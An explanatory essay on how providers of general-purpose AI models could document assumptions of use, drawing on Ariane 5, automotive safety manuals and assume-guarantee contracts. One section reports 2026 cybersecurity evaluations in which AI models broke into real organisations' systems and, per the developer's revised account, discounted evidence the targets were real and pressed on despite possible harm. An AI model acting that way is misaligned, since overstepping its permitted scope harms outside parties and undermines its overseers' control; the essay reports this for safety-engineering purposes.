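# Documenting assumptions of use for reused AI models

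## Why a model that is safe in one setting may not be safe in another

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that its developer intends other organisations to build into their own products. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots, coding tools and customer-service systems. The provider is the organisation that develops such a model and supplies it to others, and the recipient is the organisation that builds it into a product or service or uses it in its own setting. Providers run their tests before most of the eventual uses exist, so a recipient gets a model with test results from a different setting, with particular languages, users, tools and filters, and perhaps a person reading the output.

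Each of those conditions can be an assumption of use, meaning a condition that must hold in the recipient's deployment for the provider's claims about the model to apply there. The context of use is the whole deployment, including its users, inputs, task, surrounding system, human checks and possible harms. Older engineering fields have long relied on written assumptions to reuse parts. Car makers, for example, use the term "safety element out of context" for a part that a supplier develops before it knows the vehicle. To document assumptions of use for an AI model, the provider similarly writes down the conditions and passes them on, and the recipient checks them against its own setting.

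### How one model reaches many products

A model reaches recipients by three main routes, which give them different amounts of control. Through an API (application programming interface), the recipient's software sends requests over a network and the provider's servers return answers. The provider keeps the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and can filter both requests and answers. It can also change or withdraw the model while a product still depends on it. With downloadable weights, the recipient runs the model on its own machines, so nobody outside can alter it. However, filters on the provider's servers are not included with the weights, and test results that depended on those filters no longer apply. The model may also be built into another firm's product, such as a patient-records system that generates summaries. Because the recipient gets the model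 through a vendor, it may not know which model it has or how that model was tested.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes applications whose makers adapt a general model to a specific purpose, such as clinical decision support, from direct use, where people download a language model and apply it to many tasks. The paper holds that it is important to work out how the provider's safety work feeds into the application's own only for adapted applications. This seems too narrow, because someone who uses a model directly for a consequential task relies just as heavily on the provider's results and probably has less of an engineering process for catching a mismatch between those results and the actual use.

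### Hazards, guarantees and safeguards

Safety engineers usually begin from the hazard, a situation in the deployed system that could lead to harm. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a syringe pump with the wrong dosage rate. To show why they judge hazards in context, they imagine one humanoid robot in two buildings. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply on contact. In a factory the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. The robot is the same in both places, but the people near it are different, and so are the hazards. (Some writers conclude that safety is not a property of a model at all.)

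The same effect can occur with a language model, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a provider tests a model that summarises hospital discharge notes in English, and finds that one summary in 200 leaves out a drug. The provider assumes that a doctor will check every summary against the notes. If the doctor catches nine omissions in ten, one summary in 2,000 reaches a patient with a drug missing. If a clinic then sends summaries to patients without this check, ten times as many will reach them with a drug missing, even though the model hasn't changed. If the clinic's notes are in Polish, it can't rely on the one in 200 figure either, because the provider only tested the model on English notes.

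The omission rate in this example is a guarantee, which is the provider's claim about what the model will do, or how often, when the assumptions of use hold. An assumption and the guarantee that depends on it together form a safety contract ("contract" has no legal force here). The hazard is that a patient acts on an incomplete list of drugs. The doctor was a safeguard, a measure outside the model's weights that prevents or limits harm. Other safeguards include filters and limits on what the model may access.

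Test figures are hard to interpret without knowing the context of use. McDermid and colleagues observe that in evaluations of general models, jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its own refusals, succeed tens of percent of the time. Traditional safety engineering may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations. They point out that whether this gap is as hopeless as it looks depends on the context of use, which the providers' safety frameworks largely leave out.

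### Ariane 5 flight 501

Engineers faced this problem long before AI models, and the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket is an unusually well-documented case. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence and at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to the conversion of a single number.

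The number came from the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's attitude and movement so that the main computer can steer the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two such units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby, and their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4. Before launch, part of the software aligned the unit by working out which way was down and which way was north, on the assumption that the rocket stood still at a known place. This function served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement more than ten years old. On the earlier rockets, a countdown might stop in its last seconds, and keeping the alignment running let the launch team restart without waiting the 45 minutes or more that a fresh alignment takes. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different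 preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The board thought this was presumably because people considered it unwise to change software that worked.

While it ran, the alignment function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, so any larger value would cause an error. The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of such errors. To keep the processor's maximum workload within a target of 80 per cent, they protected only four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

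The reasoning held on Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept the value well below the limit for the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The value passed the limit in the standby unit 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, and the unit shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data, and the computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces broke the rocket apart, and its self-destruct system fired as designed.

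Both units were working and did what their specification required, which was to stop the processor on any exception (an error that interrupts normal running). That rule is sensible for random hardware faults, since a second unit is unlikely to fail at the same moment, but it gives no protection against a false assumption that both copies of the software contain. The board still attributed the loss to "specification and design errors", and found that when the partners chose not to protect the variable, they had not analysed or fully understood what values it could take after lift-off. The limit had therefore held on Ariane 4 without anyone fully understanding why, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a good record in one setting as evidence about another.

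The project missed chances to find the mismatch. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5 trajectory data out of the units' requirements, and nobody tested the units on that trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight used software stand-ins for the real units, partly because the project considered the units already fully qualified. The specification also listed no restrictions on use that came from how the engineers had built the software. The board wanted a list of such restrictions to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and believed that it would have exposed the conflict with the new trajectory. The board recommended that the project make all restrictions on use explicit, identify every implicit assumption in the flight software, and check the assumptions against the restrictions.

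### The evaluation incidents of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The case involved a test environment reused by several firms, not a customer's deployment, but the problem is much the same as with a reused model. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each test gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve secret information from a simulated target. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that accompany the released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic describes this as "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", so the guarantee that testing would be harmless depended on the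 assumption that the tests were isolated.

The test environment had internet access, although Anthropic believed it did not and told the models so in their instructions. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the testing partner that built the environment. Neither firm knew about it until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of an incident of its own. With the usual safeguards removed, safety depended entirely on isolation, much as it depended entirely on the trajectory on Ariane, where the variable was left unprotected.

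In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and revised its explanation. In July it had described the breaches as closer to an operational failure, in which the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. It has since found that the models' reasoning discounted considerable evidence that the internet was real, and that the models tended to press on with a task even where this could lead to harm. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Both can be true, and together they suggest a second, less obvious assumption, that a model would stop if the isolation failed. This account is Anthropic's own, but METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate.

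Reuse also spread the problem across companies. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during testing with Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces one incident that affected several customers to a single test scenario. It puts the rate of such incidents at less than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. A few trial runs would almost certainly have missed the fault. Checking the network connection directly would have taken far less effort and been much more likely to find it. Irregular now plans to work with its customers to document each test's "setup, assumptions, and parameters".

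### Four ways an assumption can fail

In both cases, people relied on a false assumption about the context. How they came to rely on it determines who could have caught the error, and when.

An assumption may never have been written down. The specification of Ariane's inertial units contained no limit on horizontal velocity, so an engineer who read all of it would have found nothing to check the new trajectory against. Fixing this is mostly up to whoever made the part, but they have to notice the assumption first, which is difficult when it has always been true. For example, a provider whose testers all write in English may not think of English as a condition of use.

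An assumption may also be written down but not read by the people who need it. Ariane comes close to this as well. The partners had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected, but Lions reported that the board found no justification directly in the source code and judged that the volume of documentation had "essentially obscured" the assumption from outside reviewers. Providers face a trade-off, since trying to write down every condition produces a longer document that fewer recipients finish.

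An unwritten or unread assumption does no damage while it stays true, as Ariane 4's flights showed, but people lose the chance to notice when it no longer holds.

Some assumptions are false from the start, such as the belief that the 2026 test environment was isolated. Anthropic had stated this in its instructions to the models. Better documentation would not have helped, because finding the error required examining the actual network. A confident written statement can even make matters worse by giving readers a reason not to check.

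Finally, an assumption can be true at first and later become false. The velocity limit was sound until a different rocket flew with the same software. Irregular describes a more gradual case, in which a test writer invents a company name that belongs to nobody and somebody later registers a website under it. (In the incident Irregular describes, its first background check had apparently missed an existing site, so the assumption was probably wrong from the beginning.) Irregular's answer is to check the names again before every run. The assumptions behind a deployed model can also become false when a provider updates the model behind an API, or when a recipient opens its service to new users or connects the model to a new tool. Any of these changes may happen without anyone rechecking the original conditions.

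## How car makers reuse parts built on stated assumptions

The board that investigated the loss of Ariane 5 wanted a mandatory list of restrictions on use for every mission-critical device. Car makers now routinely get such lists with the parts they buy. A firm that makes microcontrollers (small computers on a single chip) sells the same chip to many customers, and may not know when designing it whether a customer will use it for steering or brakes. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets the firm develop the chip based on assumptions about the vehicle, provided that whoever builds the chip into a vehicle system checks those assumptions.

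### Developing a part for an assumed vehicle

Under ISO 26262, engineers normally start from a function of the vehicle, such as power steering, that uses at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator. They identify the function's hazards and give each one an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the strictest development. They then set safety goals for the hazards and break these goals down into requirements for individual parts. A supplier that isn't designing for a particular vehicle can't work in this order because it doesn't know what its part will control.

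*Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, describes how a supplier develops a safety element out of context from assumptions. The supplier assumes a design for the surrounding system and the safety requirements that system would place on the part. It then develops and tests the part against those requirements as if a customer had set them. The part can be hardware or software, and the chip maker Renesas gives operating systems and middleware as typical software examples. The part can't be a whole vehicle function, because a function belongs to a particular vehicle.

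The supplier gives its assumptions to the integrator, the firm that builds the part into a vehicle system, in a safety manual. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, defines this manual as a document that sets out the constraints on using the part and the activities required to integrate it. The integrator, like the recipient of an AI model, has to check whether the assumptions fit its own use. By this stage it has identified the actual hazards and requirements, so it compares them with the assumed ones and checks each assumption against its design. If the assumptions match, the supplier's evidence can support the integrator's safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

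ISO 26262 also has a route for existing parts that nobody developed for reuse, which need separate qualification, and another for parts with a long enough record in service. The last route can repeat the Ariane mistake if the new use differs from the old one. (Aviation, industrial and medical rules treat reused components in their own ways.)

### The assumptions behind one microcontroller

STMicroelectronics' *Safety Manual for SPC570S family* (2015) covers a microcontroller for uses up to ASIL D. The 61-page manual numbers most of its assumptions, so an integrator can easily record a decision on each one.

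The chip has four safe states: without power, in reset, operating correctly, or explicitly signalling an internal error. STMicroelectronics's central guarantee is its claim that the chip will not leave these states for 10 milliseconds or longer. The chip may therefore stop working, but it should not produce wrong results for that long without signalling an error. The 10-millisecond figure is an assumption about how long the vehicle system around the chip can tolerate a failure before it becomes dangerous. The company calls the figure a conservative rule of thumb, and the integrator has to work out the real one.

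Many of the other assumptions concern equipment that STMicroelectronics doesn't supply. One is that the system has an external watchdog, a separate device that receives regular signals from the chip and puts the system into a safe state when they stop. The watchdog is needed because a failed power supply could disable the chip along with all its internal fault detection. Texas Instruments (2023) makes much the same assumption for some of its own processors. STMicroelectronics also assumes that external circuits monitor for excess voltage, which can destroy the chip.

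Other assumptions concern how people use the vehicle. The chip may run for at most 12 hours between start-up resets, because the safety concept relies on checking at least once per trip for safety mechanisms that have permanently failed. A delivery van that two drivers share in back-to-back shifts without ever switching it off would break this assumption, even with ordinary electronics. A table gives the expected hours at each temperature, including 4,250 hours of driving at 90 degrees Celsius, and the calculated failure rate no longer applies if the temperature profile is different. Debug mode must be off in the field because debugging tools can halt the processor or overwrite its memory.

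This industry relies on a few assumptions that most buyers would never think to ask about. Texas Instruments, for example, bases failure rates on the neutron exposure at sea level in New York City, an assumption it wrote down only because the calculation required a number. Neutrons from cosmic rays can flip bits in a chip's memory, and exposure rises with altitude, so a car in a mountain city is outside the assumption.

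A written assumption can still be unclear. STMicroelectronics gives the chip's total operating hours as 20,000, but its temperature table lists 12,500 hours of driving plus an optional 30,000 hours of charging, when the chip is also active. The engineers of an electric car would have to ask which total applies. Microchip's *System-level Hardware Safety Requirements* includes the assumption that all power supplies "should have proper bypass caps" (small components that smooth the voltage), and the integrator has to decide what is proper. The word "should" is also ambiguous. According to Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, it marks a recommendation, but the same page makes every assumption of use binding on the integrator.

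Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues argued in *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) that requirements based on assumptions are inherently ambiguous, which makes it hard to allocate responsibility along a supply chain. For example, a chip maker may sell to a firm that builds motor controllers, which sells to a car maker. The controller firm can meet some of the chip maker's assumptions itself but has to pass others on, such as the 12-hour limit, and it may reword or drop them.

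### When an assumption does not match

If the integrator finds a mismatch, it carries out an impact analysis. It may then accept the difference if the safety goals still hold, or change the vehicle's design. For instance, it could add the missing watchdog or what Šljivo and colleagues call a wrapper, which is software that converts signals into a form the part can handle. If the part itself has to change, the supplier modifies it or the integrator looks for another one.

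STMicroelectronics and Microchip have almost the same rule for integrators that don't meet an assumption. The integrator must show that its own solution works about as well, or that the issue is irrelevant to its product, perhaps because it doesn't use that module of the chip. If it can't show either, it must estimate how much the failure rate goes up. If it does none of these, the supplier's failure analysis is not valid for its product.

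An engineer who removes one of a chip's safety mechanisms can estimate the new, higher failure rate because the supplier's analysis breaks the overall rate down by cause and lists which mechanism covers which cause. Language models lack such a breakdown, so the clinic with the Polish discharge notes would have to measure for itself how often the model leaves out a drug.

An integrator can also discover that an assumption is missing. Šljivo and colleagues describe two components with timing guarantees, where one component's contract includes an assumption about compiler settings and the other's does not. Compiler settings affect how fast software runs, so the engineers should suspect that the second contract is missing an assumption, even though no check has failed.

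### The logic of contracts

Computer scientists have a precise form of the safety contract, which treats everything in it as a set of behaviours. A behaviour is one complete record of what goes into a part and what comes out over time. Let M be all the behaviours that the part can produce in any surroundings. Let A be all the behaviours in which the surroundings meet the assumption, and G all those in which the guarantee holds. The part satisfies the contract (A, G) if

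M ∩ A ⊆ G

Under this formula, the guarantee holds whenever the part's surroundings meet the assumption, A. Outside A, the contract places no condition on the part, which may keep working or fail badly. Ariane 5's inertial units were outside A once their horizontal bias value passed the limit.

A supplier can always make a contract easier to satisfy by assuming more about the vehicle. If no real vehicle could meet the assumptions, any part would satisfy the contract and the guarantee would be worthless. A long list of assumptions may be a sign of care, but it can also be a way to shift work and blame onto the customer.

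The same logic gives a rule for replacing parts. A part with contract (A′, G′) can safely replace one with contract (A, G) if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G. The new part must work in every environment where the old one could, and its guarantees must be at least as strict. Suppose a new chip signals its faults within 5 milliseconds where the old one took 10, but needs a restart every 8 hours where the old one needed one every 12. The guarantee is better but the assumption is more demanding, so a vehicle that runs for 10 hours at a stretch can't use the new chip without changes. A provider that replaces the model behind an API can break a product in the same way. The new model may score higher on every published test but depend on instructions in a format that the recipient's software doesn't produce.

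### One lifting-arm controller in two machines

Šljivo and colleagues divide contracts into strong and weak ones. A strong contract must hold in every system that uses the part, so an integrator that can't meet its assumption can't use the part as it is. A weak contract describes behaviour that only some settings need. An integrator may leave its assumption unmet, but then can't rely on the guarantee.

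The worked example is software for a wheel loader, a construction machine with a bucket on a lifting arm. When the driver presses a button, the software moves the arm to a recorded position. The developers assumed a typical loader and considered two hazards: the arm might move unintentionally, or the hydraulics might leak, which could spray a flammable oil mist onto a hot surface. They used these hazards to derive six safety requirements, most at ASIL B, and wrote six contracts to cover them.

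They then reused the software in two machines from one product line. The large loader works on closed construction sites, and its arm takes about 10 seconds to rise under full load. The small loader often works outside construction sites, for example in public services, and its arm rises twice as fast.

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee | Large loader | Small loader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strong) | The speed limit for using the software is set between 0 and 20 km/h | The software is off above that limit | Met, at 20 km/h | Met, at 10 km/h |
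| 2 (strong) | All input signals lie within stated ranges | The software is off if an input is out of range or the driver moves the lever | Met | Met |
| 3 (strong) | A timer is set to between 1 and 1.2 times the arm's full rise time | The software turns off if a movement outlasts the timer | Met | Met |
| 4 (weak) | The angle sensor and the recorded position never give a wrong value | The software never sends a wrong flow command to the hydraulics | Not met | Not met |
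| 5 (weak) | No false start request occurs and no lever signal goes missing | The software does not start by itself | Met | Met |
| 6 (weak) | The sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the arm mechanism to 0.01, and the recorded position adds no error | With flow accurate to 0.01 radians, the arm stops within 0.04 radians of its target | Not met | Met |

The developers accepted the mismatch on the large loader. It moves slowly in a controlled area and its tasks don't need much precision, so they treated its stopping accuracy as a matter of quality, not safety. The small loader works in less controlled places on tasks that need precision, so they gave it a better angle sensor and an error-detecting code that protects the recorded position. These changes satisfied contract 6 with no margin, since the three errors of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 radians add up to the full tolerance of 0.04 radians (about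 2.3 degrees). They judged contract 4 too expensive to satisfy, whether with a better sensor or by any other means, and did without it.

The contracts can help catch a wrong timer setting. The timer guards against leaks, which make the arm rise slowly or never finish rising. It must be set to between 10 and 12 seconds on the large loader and between about 5 and 6 on the small one. If someone copied the large loader's setting to the small one, the software would run normally in every ordinary test, but a leaking machine would pump oil for about twice as long as it should. With Contract 3, anyone who compares the setting with the rise time can see the error.

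Contract 2 seems to have a flaw of its own. It assumes that every input is within its range, but part of its guarantee is that the software turns off when an input is out of range. By the formula, the guarantee only has to hold when the assumption does, so, read strictly, the contract doesn't require the software to turn off. The software may well do so anyway, and the developers cite unit tests. Taking the ranges out of the assumption would fix the contract. A provider could just as easily make this mistake with an AI model, for example by assuming that users are not malicious and then guaranteeing that the model refuses malicious requests.

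The most useful part of the method for AI testing is probably the way it attaches evidence to contracts. When a guarantee rests on a test, the conditions of the test go into the assumption. An integrator can then check whether it meets the assumption and see which test results it can reuse. Software can also assemble parts of the safety case from the contracts that hold, but engineers still have to match the assumed requirements to the real ones by hand, which takes judgement. The safety argument for the large loader also omits the requirement to turn off after an overlong movement, even though contract 3 still applies to the machine, and Šljivo and colleagues give no reason for the omission.

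The case shows that the method can work under easy conditions. Both machines belong to one product line, and the same team wrote and checked the contracts. A supplier and a customer who have never met would find the method harder to use.

### Contracts with probabilities

The set formula demands that the guarantee hold every single time. No provider can claim that of a language model, so a contract for one needs probabilities. Suppose the assumption holds in at least a share 1−ε of cases, and when it holds, the guarantee holds in at least a share 1−δ. The guarantee and the assumption then hold together with probability P(A) × P(G given A), and the guarantee alone can't be less likely than that. So

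P(G) ≥ (1−ε)(1−δ)

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this gives 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405. The true figure may be higher, since the guarantee might also hold in some cases where the assumption fails, but the contract does not ensure this.

In this example, most of the possible failures come from cases outside the assumption rather than from the model. If the provider cuts the model's failure rate tenfold, to δ = 0.001, the bound rises to about 0.949. If the recipient halves the share of cases outside the assumption, to ε = 0.025, it rises to about 0.965. A recipient with these figures would gain more from checking who uses its product, and for what, than from waiting for a better model.

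The probabilistic form also makes a guarantee harder to carry over to a new setting. In the set form, a guarantee that holds in every case covered by A will hold in any setting that stays inside A. A failure rate is an average over a particular mix of cases, so it can change in a setting that fully meets the assumption but has a different mix. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the model that summarises discharge notes fails on 0.5% of short notes and 5.5% of long ones. The provider tests it on English notes, 90% of them short, and reports a failure rate of 1%. A hospital where half the notes are long will see a rate of 3%, even though all its notes are in English and so meet the stated assumption.

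The provider could fix this by making the mix of short and long notes part of the assumption, or by reporting a separate rate for each group. Separate rates are more useful because a recipient can weight them by its own mix. But the provider has to know which differences matter, and length is only one of many candidates. I think this is the hardest part of the method to carry over from chips. Chip failure rates also depend on conditions, but the list of conditions is fairly short and engineers have studied them for decades.

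### Contracts for language-model agents

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply probabilistic contracts to agents, systems in which a language model plans and carries out actions. In their example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water where needed and not disturb anyone who is resting.

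The robot's plan passes three checks, each with its own contract. Before the robot looks at the building, a user layer checks that the plan fits the instruction, the rules and the caregiver's authority. An operational layer then uses sensor data to check that the robot is certified for the current conditions, and blocks the visit to room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. While the robot moves, a functional layer limits its speed and force and stops it if someone steps into its path. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, so the probability that all three hold is a product like the one above, but with three factors. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, it is 0.857.

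These numbers are inconsistent. Bensalem and colleagues also calculate the same probability from how often the layers fail separately and together, and get 0.826. Both formulas are exact, so the results should agree, but they differ because the made-up inputs contradict each other. Another of their formulas, presented as a lower bound, gives 0.830 from the same failure rates, which is above the 0.826 they calculate as exact. That formula leaves out the cases in which all three layers fail at once, so it is an upper bound. Someone who used it to certify a robot would overstate its safety. The simplest lower bound, which needs only each layer's own success rate, is correct and gives 0.770.

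The paper's larger claim is that safe agents require this architecture. It argues this from the fact that the three checks need information that arrives at different times. For example, no filter on the caregiver's instruction can account for room 15 being closed this afternoon. This seems right, and it matters for reused models because the provider's tests happen even earlier. The formal result is that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages either breaks one of the paper's three conditions or contains the three stages in hidden form. The second option makes the claim very hard to refute, since a single component that did everything well would count as three layers.

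The conditions also fit robots better than software. The third concerns a physical path through space, which an agent that only processes refunds doesn't have. The need for checks at different times also doesn't establish that each check must have a contract with a certified probability. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, but they accept that such results don't prove their argument. They also describe their bounds as a target for certification, not yet as usable certificates, because standard statistical methods assume that the steps of an agent's run are independent, and they aren't. The paper supports a weaker claim, that separate checks with explicit assumptions are easier to audit than one check that covers everything.

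If a provider updates a reused model, the contracts can keep their structure, but every probability in them must be measured again.

### The electric motor and the cost of covering every use

McDermid and colleagues doubt that analysing a part out of context is as practical as it sounds. One of them advised on an electric vehicle with a flat "pancake" motor. A car might have one of these motors at each wheel, at each rear wheel only, on the rear axle only, or on the rear axle and at each front wheel. In their experience, accounting for all these layouts is harder than analysing one actual design.

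If each rear wheel has its own motor and one motor cuts out, the other keeps pushing and the car may pull to one side. If a single motor drives the axle, both wheels lose power together. Because the same fault leads to different hazards in different layouts, a supplier that wants to sell to every car maker has to analyze every layout, including ones that no customer will ever build.

The supplier can assume one layout and sell the motor only for that, which leaves it with less to analyse but fewer customers. STMicroelectronics found a better compromise for its microcontroller by limiting the guarantee to the chip's own behaviour. An integrator needs to know that the chip will either work or signal a fault in time, and can work out what a fault would mean for the brakes. A motor's safety is much harder to separate from the layout because the motor acts on the car directly.

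Suppliers accept the extra analysis because they can spread its cost over many sales. Šljivo and colleagues note that reusing a part saves little time or money on compliance unless its evidence can be reused too. As a rough example, suppose that analysing a part for a wide range of vehicles costs ten times as much as analysing it for one, and that each integrator's check of the assumptions costs 30% of a full analysis. Reuse then becomes cheaper at the fifteenth vehicle. A popular microcontroller would easily reach that number but a specialised motor might never do so, which means the objection and the case for reuse can both be right about different parts. These figures are invented, and neither group of researchers measured the real costs.

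A general-purpose model is an excellent candidate on cost, which thousands of recipients would share. But it is closer to the motor than to the microcontroller, because people can ask it to do almost anything and it has no reliable equivalent of the chip's error signal when an answer is wrong. McDermid and colleagues compare the analysis of a safety element out of context to the evaluations that AI developers run. Both take place before anyone knows the final use, but the car supplier begins by assuming a particular kind of vehicle with particular hazards, whereas an AI developer can run a benchmark without assuming any deployment. To follow the car industry's method, a provider would have to choose a limited number of assumed deployments, test the model against the hazards of each, and state plainly that its guarantees cover no others.

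## What the provider of a general model should state

General-purpose models have no settled list of assumptions like the numbered list STMicroelectronics wrote for its microcontroller. Ten kinds of assumption cover most of what a recipient needs to compare with its own deployment, although a given claim may depend on only two or three.

### Ten kinds of assumption

A provider should state who used the model in its tests and in which languages. Users differ in how they phrase requests and in whether they can recognise a wrong answer. If the model gives a dose ten times too high, a pharmacist will probably notice, but a worried parent may not. Language affects safety as well as accuracy, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language the provider never tested.

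The provider should describe the length, format, quality and origin of the inputs. A model that summarises hospital discharge notes may do well on typed notes and badly on scanned faxes. Origin matters because text from strangers, such as incoming email, can contain instructions aimed at the model (an attack known as prompt injection). A test on the provider's own documents wouldn't reveal a weakness to such attacks.

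Before a provider can measure errors, it has to decide what counts as an error and how bad each kind is, which depends on the task. A single accuracy figure treats a summary that omits a drug the same as one that omits the clinic's opening hours. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, suggested a way to grade tasks in a discussion paper that is not official guidance. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA would consider how independently a function acts and the consequence of relying on a wrong output. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks higher than advice on treating poison ivy, which ranks low, even though both are only information. Excess caution also counts as harm, so a model that sent everyone to the emergency department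 would do badly.

Test results apply to one version of a model, run with particular settings. These include the system prompt (standing instructions that the recipient's software sends with each request) and the temperature, which controls how much the output varies from run to run. A provider may test at a low temperature, and a recipient may then raise it to get livelier text. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that clinical studies report the version, the dates of access, the prompts and the temperature. When a vendor doesn't disclose the exact version, the paper recommends keeping representative outputs so that readers can still interpret the findings after the model has changed. A provider could make this unnecessary by naming the version and stating how long it will stay the same.

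A model's tools and permissions determine how much damage an error can do. A chatbot that misreads a request gives a bad answer, while an agent with access to files might delete the wrong folder. An error also becomes more likely the longer the model works unsupervised. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, the model gets through 20 steps without an error about 82% of the time, but through 200 steps only about 13% of the time. The provider should therefore state which tools the model had, what it could change with them, and how long it worked before a person looked at the results.

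The provider should also state which filters and monitoring were on for each result. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests without either, while a provider that releases weights may have tested them with filters that recipients don't get. Publishing results both with and without filters would help recipients whether they use a hosted model or download the weights.

For human review, the provider should state the reviewers' qualifications, what they see, how long they have, and whether they can stop an output from going further. "A person checks the output" is too vague, because these conditions affect how many errors a reviewer catches. A doctor with five minutes for each summary and the full notes on screen may catch nine omissions in ten, but would catch fewer with thirty seconds and no notes.

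How reliably a model refuses harmful requests depends on how hard people try to get round the refusal. Some type a blunt request once, while others spend days on it or write software that tries thousands of variations. The provider should state how much skill, time and access its testers had. A test of casual misuse may be enough for a company that offers the model to fifty employees, but a public chatbot needs a tougher test.

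Recipients of weights often modify the model by fine-tuning it, merging it with another, or quantising it (storing the weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware). Any of these can change behaviour that the provider tested. The provider can test a quantised version itself and state which claims still hold. It can't test a model fine-tuned on a recipient's own data, so in that case it can only state which claims the recipient has to test again.

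Finally, recipients need to know how much notice they will get of an update or withdrawal, and how they will hear about defects. If a hospital needs six months to check a replacement model, sixty days' notice leaves it with an unchecked model, or none, for four months. Developers can't recall open weights once they release them. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a framework that Partnership on AI wrote with companies, civil society groups and academics, notes that developers can't effectively decommission the systems that others build from released weights. Developers can still publish a warning.

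### A form for one entry

A list of conditions is of little use unless recipients can tell what depends on each one. Five fields per entry would make this clear: the condition, the claim that depends on it, the evidence for the claim, what happens if the condition is false, and how a recipient can check the condition. The condition and the claim together form a safety contract. Providers may be tempted to skip the fourth field, because filling it in means testing the model where it works badly. The last field matters because a confident statement can be wrong, as it was about the supposedly isolated test environment.

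Model cards, the documents in which providers describe their models, often contain much vaguer statements. The table shows two typical ones, each with a rewrite for the model that summarises discharge notes. The numbers are made up.

| Field | Instead of "not for high-risk use" | Instead of "may be less accurate in some languages" |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A doctor checks every summary against the full notes before a patient receives it | The notes are in English or Spanish |
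| Claim | At most one summary in 1,000 reaches a patient with a drug missing | The model leaves a drug out of at most one summary in 100 |
| Evidence | The model left a drug out of 20 of 4,000 summaries; doctors caught 180 of 200 omissions planted as a test | In 2,000 notes per language, the model left out a drug in 10 English, 11 Spanish and 60 Polish summaries; the provider tested no other language |
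| If the condition is false | About one summary in 200 reaches a patient with a drug missing | About 3 in 100 Polish summaries lack a drug; the rate in other languages is unknown |
| How to check | Confirm that the software can't send a summary without a doctor's approval, then plant omissions and count how many the doctors catch | Count the languages in a month's notes, then test a sample in each language that the provider did not |

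The evidence for the first claim suggests a rate of about one summary in 2,000, so a claim of one in 1,000 allows for some chance variation.

The provider would need other entries, for example on use in emergencies, to replace everything that "not for high-risk use" might cover. But a clinic that reads the original line has to guess whether a discharge summary is high-risk, and it has an incentive to guess that it isn't. From the entry, it learns that skipping the doctor's check means about ten times as many faulty summaries.

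Real statements can be just as hard to act on. *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development* (St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues) quotes Microsoft's warning that its healthcare models are "not designed or intended to be deployed in clinical settings as-is". "As-is" suggests that some change would make the models suitable, but the warning doesn't specify one. Microsoft may have no clinical evidence either way. If so, it should write "none" in the evidence field, so that a hospital knows it must produce all the evidence itself.

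*Enhancing Software Product Lines with Machine Learning Components* (Cobaleda, Carvajal and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the form a provider's statement should take. It is a proposal for firms that build families of similar products from shared components, and it gives the example of a module that detects fraud in online shops. The module's accuracy is listed by context: 95% for domestic transactions during the week, 90% for domestic ones at weekends, 88% for international ones during the week and 75% for international ones at weekends. From this list, a shop that sells mainly abroad at weekends can expect about five times as many errors as one that sells at home on weekdays.

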